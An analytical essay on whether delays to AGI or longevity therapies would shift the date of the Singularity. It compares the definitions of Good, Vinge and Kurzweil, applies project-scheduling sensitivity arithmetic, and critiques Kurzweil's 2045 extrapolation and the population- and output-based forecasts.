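# Does the Date of the Singularity Depend on When AGI or Longevity Therapies Arrive?

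## What the question asks and how an answer can be measured

The Singularity is a hypothesised period of technological change too fast and too deep for ordinary human affairs to continue as before. In most accounts, it happens because computers match and then exceed human thinking, so progress is no longer limited to a human pace. Many who expect the Singularity think it will come within a few decades, and some have named a year. Their forecasts may assume that machines will reason as well as people by a certain date, or that chips will keep getting cheaper. Some also hope that medicine will keep them alive long enough to see it. If these technologies don't arrive on schedule, how far the date of the Singularity moves depends on which of them it requires, and that depends on what "Singularity" means.

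### Three meanings of the word

The oldest of the three ideas comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

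The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage with approval and added a consequence that Good had not pursued. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once something more intelligent than us drives events, we can no longer say what happens next. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds that did this faster still would differ from us as we differ from the lower animals. He suggested that computers might become superhumanly intelligent, that large networks might "wake up", or that people might become superhuman through intimate interfaces with machines or biological improvement of the brain. He said that he would be surprised if the singularity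 came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word more broadly than Vinge. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that human life cannot go back to what it was. Machine intelligence plays a large part in this, but the driving force is technology's general tendency to speed up. Kurzweil also rejects Vinge's horizon. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people can think abstractly enough, even with unimproved brains, to say meaningful things about life afterwards. His usage is arguably closer to the first recorded one. In the 1950s, Stanislaw Ulam reported that John von Neumann had spoken of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", and Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal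 progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The clearest map of these positions comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, called them Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are modest enough to hold together:

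- Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming.
- Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind, beyond a mere supply of new gadgets.
- Minds that can improve minds close a loop, and the loop feeds itself.

The strong versions of the three schools' claims contradict one another. The strong Accelerating Change claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive. The strong Event Horizon claim is that nobody can predict anything after smarter-than-human intelligence arrives. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches superintelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who extends Moore's law, the long-running growth in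 the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. Making any prediction about that period contradicts the strong Event Horizon, and assuming that progress continues at its old pace once much faster minds take over the work contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion.

The choice among the three meanings matters here because each ties the date to a different event. For Good, the date is when a machine can improve on its own design, so by definition it requires a sufficiently capable AI. For Vinge, it is when the first greater-than-human intelligence of any sort appears, so if AI is late, a brain interface might get there first. Kurzweil's meaning has no single triggering invention. He grants that growth rates stay finite, so the curve never becomes vertical, and the date is wherever the forecaster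 decides that change has become fast enough. He also argues that when one way of building computers runs out, another takes over. If he is right, a delay in any one technology should matter rather little. Someone who takes the year from Kurzweil's curves and the event from Good's argument therefore has no settled answer to how a delay would affect the date.

### Milestones that are not the Singularity

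Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a human can. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though writers differ on how capable it must be. Yudkowsky describes it as a mind orders of magnitude more powerful than a human one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, uses "superintelligence" loosely for a system with the cognitive and computing power of all human civilisation combined, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* (2024). An AI could beat every individual human at everything and still fall well short of Goertzel's definition. The same article applies the word "singularity" to the arrival of AGI itself. Under that usage, a year's delay to AGI delays the Singularity by a year by definition,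 so the relationship between the two dates needs no investigation.

Longevity therapies are treatments that would lengthen healthy life well beyond its present span by slowing or reversing ageing. The most ambitious goal is longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Vinge and Kurzweil both mention very long lives mainly as a result of the Singularity. Vinge thought immortality achievable in the best of the worlds that might follow, and Kurzweil promised in his 2005 chapter that we will be able to live as long as we want. Because a result cannot delay its cause, late therapies would delay the Singularity only if longer lives also helped bring it about, and that claim needs a separate argument.

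Goertzel separates all these milestones from the Singularity explicitly. In his undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* he writes that we might achieve human-level AGI, radical extension of the healthy lifespan "and other cool stuff well before a Singularity". He thinks this especially likely if people choose to throttle the development of AGI for a while, to improve the odds that the Singularity goes well. His dates fit the remark. Without a massive and well-managed infusion of money he expects AGI between 2020 and 2035; the Singularity he places anywhere from 2020 to 2100, with Kurzweil's 2045 as a plausible guess. If the Singularity always followed AGI by the same interval, the two ranges would be equally wide. One spans fifteen years and the other eighty, so most of Goertzel's uncertainty about the Singularity must come from something other than the arrival of AGI. (He attaches no probabilities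 to the ranges, and too much should not hang on their exact widths.)

Goertzel has also suggested a shorter gap. At a conference in March 2024, Live Science reported, he said that a radically superhuman AGI could follow human-level AGI within a few years, unless the AGI held back its own development out of conservatism. In both statements, the length of the gap depends partly on a choice made by humans or by an AI. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, had explored an extreme case in which people build a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers to delay the Singularity, perhaps forever. In that case, AGI would pass the human level without the Singularity following.

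### Sensitivity and slack

Sensitivity measures how much the Singularity's date depends on when a given technology arrives. It is the number of years the Singularity's date moves for each year the technology is delayed. A sensitivity of 0 means that the technology is not a step toward the Singularity, or at least not one that determines its date. A sensitivity of 1 means that each year of delay in the technology delays the Singularity by a year. A value between 0 and 1 means that something absorbs part of the delay, and a value above 1 means that something amplifies it.

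People who plan large projects face the same problem and have worked out the arithmetic. A builder, for example, wants to know whether late windows will delay the house. *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures* (Krivulin, 1993) shows that, for several broad classes of network, the quantity of interest can be written using only maximum, minimum and addition. In a project, an activity's finishing time is the maximum of the finishing times of the activities it has to wait for, plus its own duration. The minimum applies where the first arrival is enough. In one of the paper's examples, a queueing network, a server waits for its next customer from either of two other stations, and the customer who finishes sooner sets the time.

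The same operations apply to technologies. Suppose that technology A is due in 2035 and technology B in 2040. If the Singularity requires both, its date is the maximum of the two, 2040. If either is enough, its date is the minimum, 2035. The Singularity could also follow A after a further stage of fixed length, or not depend on A at all.

| What the Singularity requires | A on time | A 3 years late | A 8 years late |
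|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 2040 | 2040 | 2043 |
| Either A or B | 2035 | 2038 | 2040 |
| A, then a further stage of 5 years | 2040 | 2043 | 2048 |
| B alone | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |

In the first row, A can be up to five years late without delaying the Singularity, because B is later still. Planners call this slack total float. *Activity networks determine project performance* (2022) defines it as the time by which an activity's end can slip without affecting the end of the project, and treats a dependency as transmitting delay when its slack is smaller than the delay upstream. So a three-year delay to A has no effect on the Singularity's date, and an eight-year delay to A delays the Singularity by three years. B has no slack, so each year of delay to B delays the Singularity by a year.

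When either technology is enough, the roles reverse and A sets the date. Any delay to A then postpones the singularity by the same amount, but only until B arrives, so an eight-year delay to A moves the date by just five years. Delaying B changes nothing as long as A comes on time.

Whether AGI is necessary for the Singularity and whether a late AGI would delay it are therefore different questions. In the first row of the table, A is necessary, but delaying it by three years does not change the date of the Singularity. The same delay makes the date three years later in the second row, even though A is not necessary there.

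Both patterns appear in current thinking about AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development, by improving software, improving chip technology, and expanding chip production. A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion needs the first two, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. The software loop will probably be the first that AI can run and has the shortest time lags, while chip production, which involves building new factories, will probably be the last and has the longest. If the software loop is powerful enough to drive an explosion alone, a delay in automating chip design has a sensitivity of 0. If it isn't, the explosion has to wait for chip technology, and the same delay may have a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity therefore depends on the strength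 of the software loop, which can't be determined from dates alone.

None of these arrangements can give a sensitivity above 1. Each activity occurs only once on any path through a project, so an extra year spent on it delays the finish by at most a year. A sensitivity above 1 requires a stage whose length depends on when it starts. For example, a probe that misses its launch window by a week may wait two years for the planets to line up again. Let AGI arrive at date A and let the remaining stage take g(A) years. Then the Singularity comes at T = A + g(A), and its sensitivity to AGI is 1 + g′(A), where g′(A) is the change in the length of the remaining stage for each year that AGI is late. If the stage always takes five years, g′ is zero and the sensitivity is 1. Suppose instead that AGI comes four years late. If more chips are available by then and the remaining stage takes three years instead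 of five, the Singularity is two years late and the sensitivity is 0.5. If investors have lost interest and the stage takes seven years, the Singularity is six years late and the sensitivity is 1.5. Much of the dispute about late AGI is over the sign and size of g′.

### When the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows that A will come in 2035. Slack is enough to show which activities are critical when durations are known, but *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* explains that uncertain durations call for a probability instead. (PERT is a standard method for planning projects whose stages have uncertain lengths.) This is the probability that an activity is on the critical path, the longest chain of activities through the project, which determines when the project ends. *Sensitivity Analysis and Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Stochastic Activity Networks* (Wan, Fu and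 Marcus, 2021) calls this probability the activity's criticality and relies on a result that Bowman proved in 1994. If every possible duration of an activity gets longer by the same small amount, the expected finishing time moves later by that amount multiplied by the activity's criticality.

A small example shows why. Suppose A arrives in 2030 or 2040 with equal probability, and B arrives in 2035 or 2045, also with equal probability and independently of A. If the Singularity requires both, the four equally likely combinations put it in 2035, 2045, 2040 or 2045, which averages to early 2041. A is the later of the two only when it arrives in 2040 and B arrives in 2035. Delaying A by a year therefore changes the date in only that combination and moves the average by a quarter of a year, which matches the one-quarter probability that A sets the date. If either technology is enough, A sets the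 date in the other three combinations, and a one-year delay moves the average by three quarters of a year. The two figures always add up to 1, because the earlier and later dates have the same sum as A's date and B's date, and delaying A by a year adds one year to that sum.

A forecast can have a sensitivity of 0.25 even if, in every scenario it considers, a delay to A either delays the singularity by the same amount or doesn't delay it at all. The fraction reflects uncertainty about which scenario is the real one, with a 25% probability that the delay carries over.

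The rule holds only for short delays. Wan and colleagues cite a warning by Cho and Yum (2004) that it is inaccurate for larger changes, because an activity's criticality changes with its duration. In the example above, if the Singularity requires both technologies, the rule implies that a ten-year delay to A would delay the Singularity by two and a half years. Recalculating with the four combinations gives five years. The later A gets, the more likely it is to arrive last, so each further year of delay to A has a larger effect than the one before. If either technology is enough, the rule overestimates the delay, giving seven and a half years when the correct figure is again five, because B becomes more likely to arrive first. The effect of a twenty-year delay therefore can't be estimated simply by multiplying the effect of a one-year delay by twenty.

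### Causing a delay and learning of one

The calculation also assumes that the dates are independent, as Wan and colleagues do for the activities in their networks. This is doubtful for technologies, and if the dates are not independent, the phrase "if AGI is late" is ambiguous.

The question can be read causally, as being about what would follow if AGI arrived five years later and everything else stayed the same. A treaty that halted the training of large models for five years would come close to this, although chips would presumably keep improving in the meantime. All the sensitivities given above measure this kind of effect. The question can also be read evidentially, as being about what to infer from a delay. If AGI has not arrived by 2040, somebody who had expected it by 2035 has to work out what probably delayed it before deciding what to believe now, because the same cause may also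 affect other things.

The two readings can give very different numbers. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. If intelligence is easy to engineer, AGI comes in 2035 and the Singularity two years later. If it is hard, AGI comes in 2045 and the Singularity twenty years later. The average expected date is then 2040 for AGI and 2051 for the Singularity. If 2036 arrives without AGI, an observer learns that intelligence is hard to engineer and moves the expected date of AGI back five years, to 2045, and that of the Singularity back fourteen years, to 2065. The expected date of the Singularity has moved almost three years for each year that the expected date of AGI has moved. Yet in either case, causing a one-year delay to AGI would postpone the Singularity by exactly one year. The extra years come entirely from what the observer has learned about how hard the remaining work is.

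In his original essay, Vinge imagined the symptoms people should expect to see if the Singularity were not going to happen. He suggested that hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it. One possible reason was that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Another was that the philosophical arguments against machine minds were correct. Vinge concluded from such evidence that "we might never see a Singularity", which is a much stronger claim than that it would be late.

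How much we should infer from a delay depends on its cause. The absence of AGI is strong evidence that it is hard to build if well-funded laboratories have tried everything they could think of and failed, but weak evidence if governments stopped the work or something like Goertzel's AI nanny is holding progress back. A delay caused by a chip shortage or a long recession would be evidence of intermediate strength. Either might well slow medical research too, so AGI and longevity therapies would both arrive late without one having delayed the other.

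### Date, probability and speed

A delay can change the Singularity's date, the probability that it happens at all, and how quickly events unfold once it begins. Goertzel treats date and probability separately. He thinks a Singularity will probably arrive, but that a world war or an engineered plague might prevent it, and he gives his range of dates apart from that judgment. But the two can interact. If each year carries a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe that permanently rules out the Singularity, a ten-year delay removes about a twentieth of its probability. And if the Singularity might never happen, its average date is undefined, so a forecaster has to use the median or the probability that it happens by a given year.

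The speed of the change is a separate question. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What are the differences between a singularity* notes that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both expect very fast change eventually but disagree about whether it will be sudden and local or gradual and widespread. A delay to AGI could change only the speed of takeoff, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Suppose AGI was due in 2035 and superintelligence six years later. If AGI instead arrives in 2040 and superintelligence follows in one year, superintelligence still arrives in 2041. If the Singularity is dated from superintelligence, its date hasn't changed, but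 people have one year to adjust instead of six.

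## Forecasts that extrapolate long trends

The best-known date for the Singularity is 2045. Kurzweil reached it in *The Singularity Is Near* by extending the falling price of computing until the machines built in a single year would far outperform all human brains combined. Others have found dates in the first half of this century by extending the growth of population or of the world economy. Neither AGI nor longevity therapy is an input to these calculations, so a delay to either does not change the dates. The dates change if the trend turns out steeper or shallower than assumed, or if the forecaster picks a different point on the curve.

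### Kurzweil's calculation

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), from a research project that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the argument from the book. The main steps are these:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
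3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so a year's production will come to 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity because he expected a billionfold increase in intelligence by then. He expected the machines built each year in the early 2030s to already match the capacity of all humanity, and to use that capacity better by running accurately and at full power. But he judged that this would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough to count as the Singularity.

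If we take "the early 2030s" as 2031, the whole argument fits in one line:

T = 2031 + log₁₀(M) / r

Here, a year's production must reach M times the capacity of all human brains, and computing per dollar grows by r orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each year. Kurzweil's M is 10⁹. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in 14 years makes r about 0.64, so computing per dollar grows 4.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every five and a half months.

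Mistakes about levels hardly change the date this formula gives. A threshold ten times higher delays it by about a year and a half, as does a tenfold shortfall in spending or a tenfold underestimate of the brain's computing capacity. If every neuron did a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil supposed, the date would slip by less than five years. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2001 that changing his estimate of brain capacity by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. AI Impacts fairly objects that he compares brains with the computers produced in a year rather than with all the computers in use. But at his growth rate, even if computers lasted forever, counting them all would add only about a third to the total and make the date two months earlier.

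But if the slope, r, is half what he assumed, the nine orders of magnitude take 28 years and the Singularity comes around 2060.

### The slope so far

*Chip performance per dollar*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks performance per dollar for the chips that now do most AI computing, using the sales, prices and rated performance of 24 chips. By its estimate, the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, a little over a quarter of the slope Kurzweil needs. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years is a short sample, and the later rate is arguably the better guide, but even a doubling every year is less than half of Kurzweil's slope.

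Kurzweil's own recent figures don't support the date either. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts the doubling time at about sixteen months and estimates that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the earlier book appeared. Both figures imply a slope of about 0.23. He nevertheless concludes that we have kept on schedule.

| Threshold, as a multiple of all human brains | Slope in the 2005 book (0.64) | Kurzweil's 2024 doubling time (0.23) | Epoch AI's measurement (0.17) |
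|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 2036 | 2044 | 2048 |
| One million | 2040 | 2058 | 2066 |
| One billion | 2045 | 2071 | 2083 |
| One trillion | 2050 | 2084 | 2100 |

The table favors Kurzweil because every column assumes his starting point of 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2031. In a June 2024 interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave the latest point on his graph as 135 billion calculations per second for a dollar. Price-performance would have to improve about 700-fold in well under a decade to reach that starting point.

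In 2001 Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, and the points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. If the doubling time kept shrinking, it might well be down to months by the 2030s. In the 2024 interview, however, he called the same relationship "an absolutely straight line". If growth follows a straight line with the slope of the past two decades, $1,000 will buy far less than 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2045. His date for the singularity therefore depends on the doubling time shrinking again.

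More spending could make up some of the difference, because the threshold concerns total production. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. From Kurzweil's starting point, that rate would bring the Singularity in 2053 or 2054. But more than half of this growth comes from increased spending, which can't keep rising this fast. Buyers spent about $60 billion on these chips in the last quarter of 2025. If spending kept growing at the implied rate of nearly 70% a year, it would exceed world economic output before 2040. After that, further growth in computing power could come only from falling prices.

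Better algorithms might do more. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, which is within the range of current estimates. Together with Epoch AI's 49%, this makes a 4.5-fold gain each year, almost exactly the rate Kurzweil expected from hardware alone. 2045 can therefore be defended, but only by changing what he was counting, because his figure for the brain measures raw computation. The date would also depend on how quickly researchers find better algorithms. Since AI now does part of that research, late progress in AI could delay the Singularity after all.

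### Human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges exchanging text messages with it and with people will be unable to tell them apart. In his interview he equated this with AGI. He got the date from the same graph as 2045. He estimated that matching a human takes about a trillion calculations per second (evidently per dollar, as on the graph) and that the trend line would reach that level in 2029.

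The slower growth rate does not delay the 2029 forecast, at least as far as hardware is concerned. Going from 135 billion to a trillion is an increase by a factor of about seven, which a sixteen-month doubling time would reach by 2027 and Epoch AI's rate by 2028. The same measurements push the 2045 forecast back by decades because an error in the growth rate shifts the date more when more growth remains.

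The sixteen years between the two dates are the time Kurzweil expected computing to need, at its usual pace of improvement, to get from one point on the curve to another. Readers often take them as his estimate of how long human-level machines will need to become vastly superhuman, but nothing in the calculation supports that reading. In the interview, he said that human-level AI would probably come sooner than 2029, but that he was sticking with 2045. If he thought that the Singularity followed AGI after a fixed interval, he would have had to move both dates. In the terms of the previous section, Kurzweil gives AGI a sensitivity of 0. He still held to both dates in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu, 2026).

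His description of the event is harder to square with the arithmetic. In the 2024 book, the Singularity is the point at which we merge with AI. Nanotechnology will let us add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to our own brains, starting in the 2030s, and by 2045 this will have extended our minds "many millions-fold". Kurzweil takes a practical interest in such devices; Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces. But suppose that safe, fast interfaces are twenty years late. Factories could still turn out 10³⁵ computations per second in 2045, and the calculation would be satisfied, yet nobody would have merged with anything. If merging is what makes the Singularity, its date is the later of two dates, one for the computing and one for the interface, and Kurzweil has calculated only one of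 them. (Life extension, which he also forecasts, has no place in the calculation either.)

The predicted size of the change has shifted too. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, quotes him as expecting us to multiply our effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045. In his 2024 book, the figure is in the millions. He may be measuring slightly different things, but a thousandfold increase takes thirteen years at a sixteen-month doubling time, and he still gives the date as 2045.

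That supports AI Impacts' main objection, that the threshold is arbitrary. If the Singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should happen when annual production reaches a billion times all human intelligence. Even if the billion is only an upper bound, a level by which something drastic must have happened, it might happen at any earlier point, including the early 2030s. Kurzweil gives no reason why machines equal to the whole of humanity would fail to cause it. Raising the threshold from one to a billion times all human intelligence delays the date by fourteen years at his own growth rate and by about fifty at the measured rate.

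### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is his theory of why the curve should continue whatever happens to particular technologies. He regards technology as an evolutionary process, in which each stage supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. As the results become more useful, people also put more resources into the work, and the rate of growth itself rises.

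A single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as the method nears its limits. Its successor then starts its own S-curve, and the successive curves add up to something close to a continuous exponential. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it, with optical, DNA and quantum computing among the other candidates.

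In the mathematical version, V is the computing power a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially. The next step adds N, the amount spent on computing, and lets W grow in proportion to N times V. If N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V. The printed closed formula has that growth rate rising only linearly, but the curve fitted to twentieth-century machines has it rising exponentially. V would need stronger feedback to reach infinity at a finite date. On the 2001 curve, 2049 is the year when $1,000 buys the computing power of the whole human race.

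These quantities don't include AGI or any other named invention. Any error would be in the constants. One of them sets how much new knowledge each unit of computing power yields, and Kurzweil gives it the same value in 1900, when clerks used calculating machines, as in 2040, when machines may be doing the research themselves. It would probably rise sharply if AIs start doing research, and fall if they don't and human researchers run short of ideas. Yudkowsky complained about this in a comment on *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He wrote that Kurzweil sees no role for self-improving AI or nanotechnology except to keep progress on the curve already drawn.

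The claim that no single technology matters also depends on having a successor ready. If optical and three-dimensional computing are both close to working, a delay to one doesn't slow growth, because whichever arrives first can sustain it. If neither is ready when the old method levels off, growth stalls, and each year of waiting delays the Singularity by a year unless the successor makes up the lost growth. Four past transitions are decent evidence that computing has usually had a replacement ready, but they don't establish a law like gravity. Aaronson notes that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually flattens and that events such as the Great Depression have disturbed his curves, yet expects the trends to continue more or less unabated until they meet physical limits. Aaronson himself saw "a few fragile and improbable victories", and pointed to transport and energy as fields where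 progress seemed to have slowed.

### Allen's objection

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the most direct case against the 2045 date. They argued that the Singularity needs more than cheap computing. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI also requires software, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a sufficient understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience would have to accelerate massively. They expected it to slow instead because of a "complexity brake": the more we learn about a system like the brain, the more complicated it proves to be and the harder the next step becomes.

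In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was attacking. Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments about software. The complaint was partly reasonable, since Kurzweil had never claimed that hardware was sufficient. In the book, he argues that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, that databases of brain scans and models also double in about a year, and that working models follow soon after the data. He also held that the brain's design must be much simpler than its finished wiring, because the genome can hold only a modest amount of information.

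However, scanner resolution and database size are inputs to understanding, and doubling the data doesn't necessarily double what anyone understands. AI Impacts also found that Kurzweil argues the software will develop quickly but never converts "quickly" into years and compares it with the hardware, so we can't tell whether the software would arrive in time. It concluded that settling the matter would take better measures of progress in neuroscience.

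Developers built today's most capable AI systems by training large neural networks on large amounts of data, not by reverse engineering the brain. This approach is closest to Allen's third route, and it takes an enormous amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. So Kurzweil was right that cheap hardware would matter a great deal to software, though his reason was mostly wrong, and Allen's doubts about neuroscience proved less important than they looked. The logical point behind Allen's objection still stands. If the software is late, the formula will have pointed to a year in which the world had many fast computers but lacked sufficiently intelligent software.

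### Population and world output

People have also extended the growth of world population to a singularity. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to population estimates covering two thousand years. They found that the population was close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. For 1960, with 67 years left, this gives about 2.7 billion, not far from the true figure of around 3 billion. Under this formula, the population goes to infinity as the date in the title approaches.

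The forecast used only dates and population figures, so a delay to any invention could not have changed it. No invention was needed to make it wrong, either. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%, largely because people who became richer chose to have fewer children. On the forecast date, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason why the pattern had held for so long. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) assumes that each person has some chance of making a discovery, that everyone can then use it, and that for most of history the food supply limited the population. More people then produce more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people, so the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. Kremer found roughly this in estimates reaching back a million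 years. The end of the last ice age also provided something like a natural experiment, because rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. By about 1500, the larger regions, which could support more people from the start, had more advanced technology and denser populations. This is much better evidence than a fitted curve because it tests the proposed cause. Kremer also allowed for birth rates falling as incomes rise, so his model does not predict an infinite population in 2026.

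David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) extrapolates the value of everything the world produces, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and a model that allows for random shocks. The model's median date for an economic explosion is 2047. I would attribute its closeness to Kurzweil's 2045 to chance, because the two forecasts use different data, measures and thresholds, and correcting the slope moves Kurzweil's date by decades.

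Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal prediction, and he thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion. But the fitted curve does not include AI. If AGI came twenty years late, the forecast would change only after the delay had lowered the output figures and someone had refitted the model. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the earlier pattern would suggest.

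In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus identified the conditions under which cheap computing would make economic growth accelerate without limit, and looked for signs of them. The crucial condition is that information and computers can readily replace other goods and inputs, above all human labour. Otherwise, slowly improving parts of the economy hold back the rest, however cheap computing gets. If the condition holds, capital's share of income should rise towards 100% and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests came out negative, and even the trends that pointed towards a singularity put it many decades away.

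Nordhaus's approach has an advantage over the others because it includes how readily computers replace labour, which AGI would change. An AI that could do all of a person's cognitive work would replace labour far more readily than the computers in his data did. His results therefore give little guide to an economy with AGI, but they suggest that AGI could greatly affect the date of the singularity. Fitting curves to population or output could not have shown this.

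### Why the omission proves nothing

A forecast that leaves out a technology has zero sensitivity to it, whatever the technology's real effect. Similarly, a prediction of a train's arrival based only on its average speed so far would be the same for any engine, even though the train will stop if the engine fails.

Defenders of long trends can reasonably reply that the record already includes wars, depressions, and many technologies that came late, and that computing kept getting cheaper through all of them. That is evidence that one kind of hardware can substitute for another while people do the research. But the record includes no period when machines were due to take over the research and failed to do so, so we can't use it to estimate how many years of delay such a failure would cause.

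## The intelligence-explosion argument and where dates enter it

Every trend in the previous section comes from a time when people did the research. I. J. Good's argument is about what would happen once machines did it instead, and it uses neither a trend nor a date.

### Good's argument

Good's ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines. If people built it, then the machine, as the better designer, could build something better than itself. Its successor could do the same, which is why Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

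Good's argument doesn't depend on his estimate that someone would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. That forecast failed, but the argument is about what would follow if such a machine existed. The argument doesn't depend on a particular design either. Good expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would use, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them.

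The argument has two gaps. A machine that could design a better one might not do so. And even after a long series of better machines, the latest might not be much more capable than the first, if each improvement is smaller than the last.

### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

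| Step | Claim, in each case "absent defeaters" | Time phrase | Chalmers's gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | There will be AI | "before long" | "within centuries" |
| Premise 2 | If there is AI, there will be AI+ | "soon after" | "within decades" |
| Premise 3 | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | "soon after" | "within decades" |
| Conclusion | There will be AI++ | "before too long" | one "before long" plus two "soon after"s, or roughly "within centuries" with an extra century or so allowed |

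All three premises include a time interval. In the first it runs from the present, and in the other two it runs from an earlier event, whenever that event happens. Chalmers chose conservative glosses. He thought "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", and noted that some people would say "within days" for the last step.

His main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it by closely simulating its internal processes, and that a good enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

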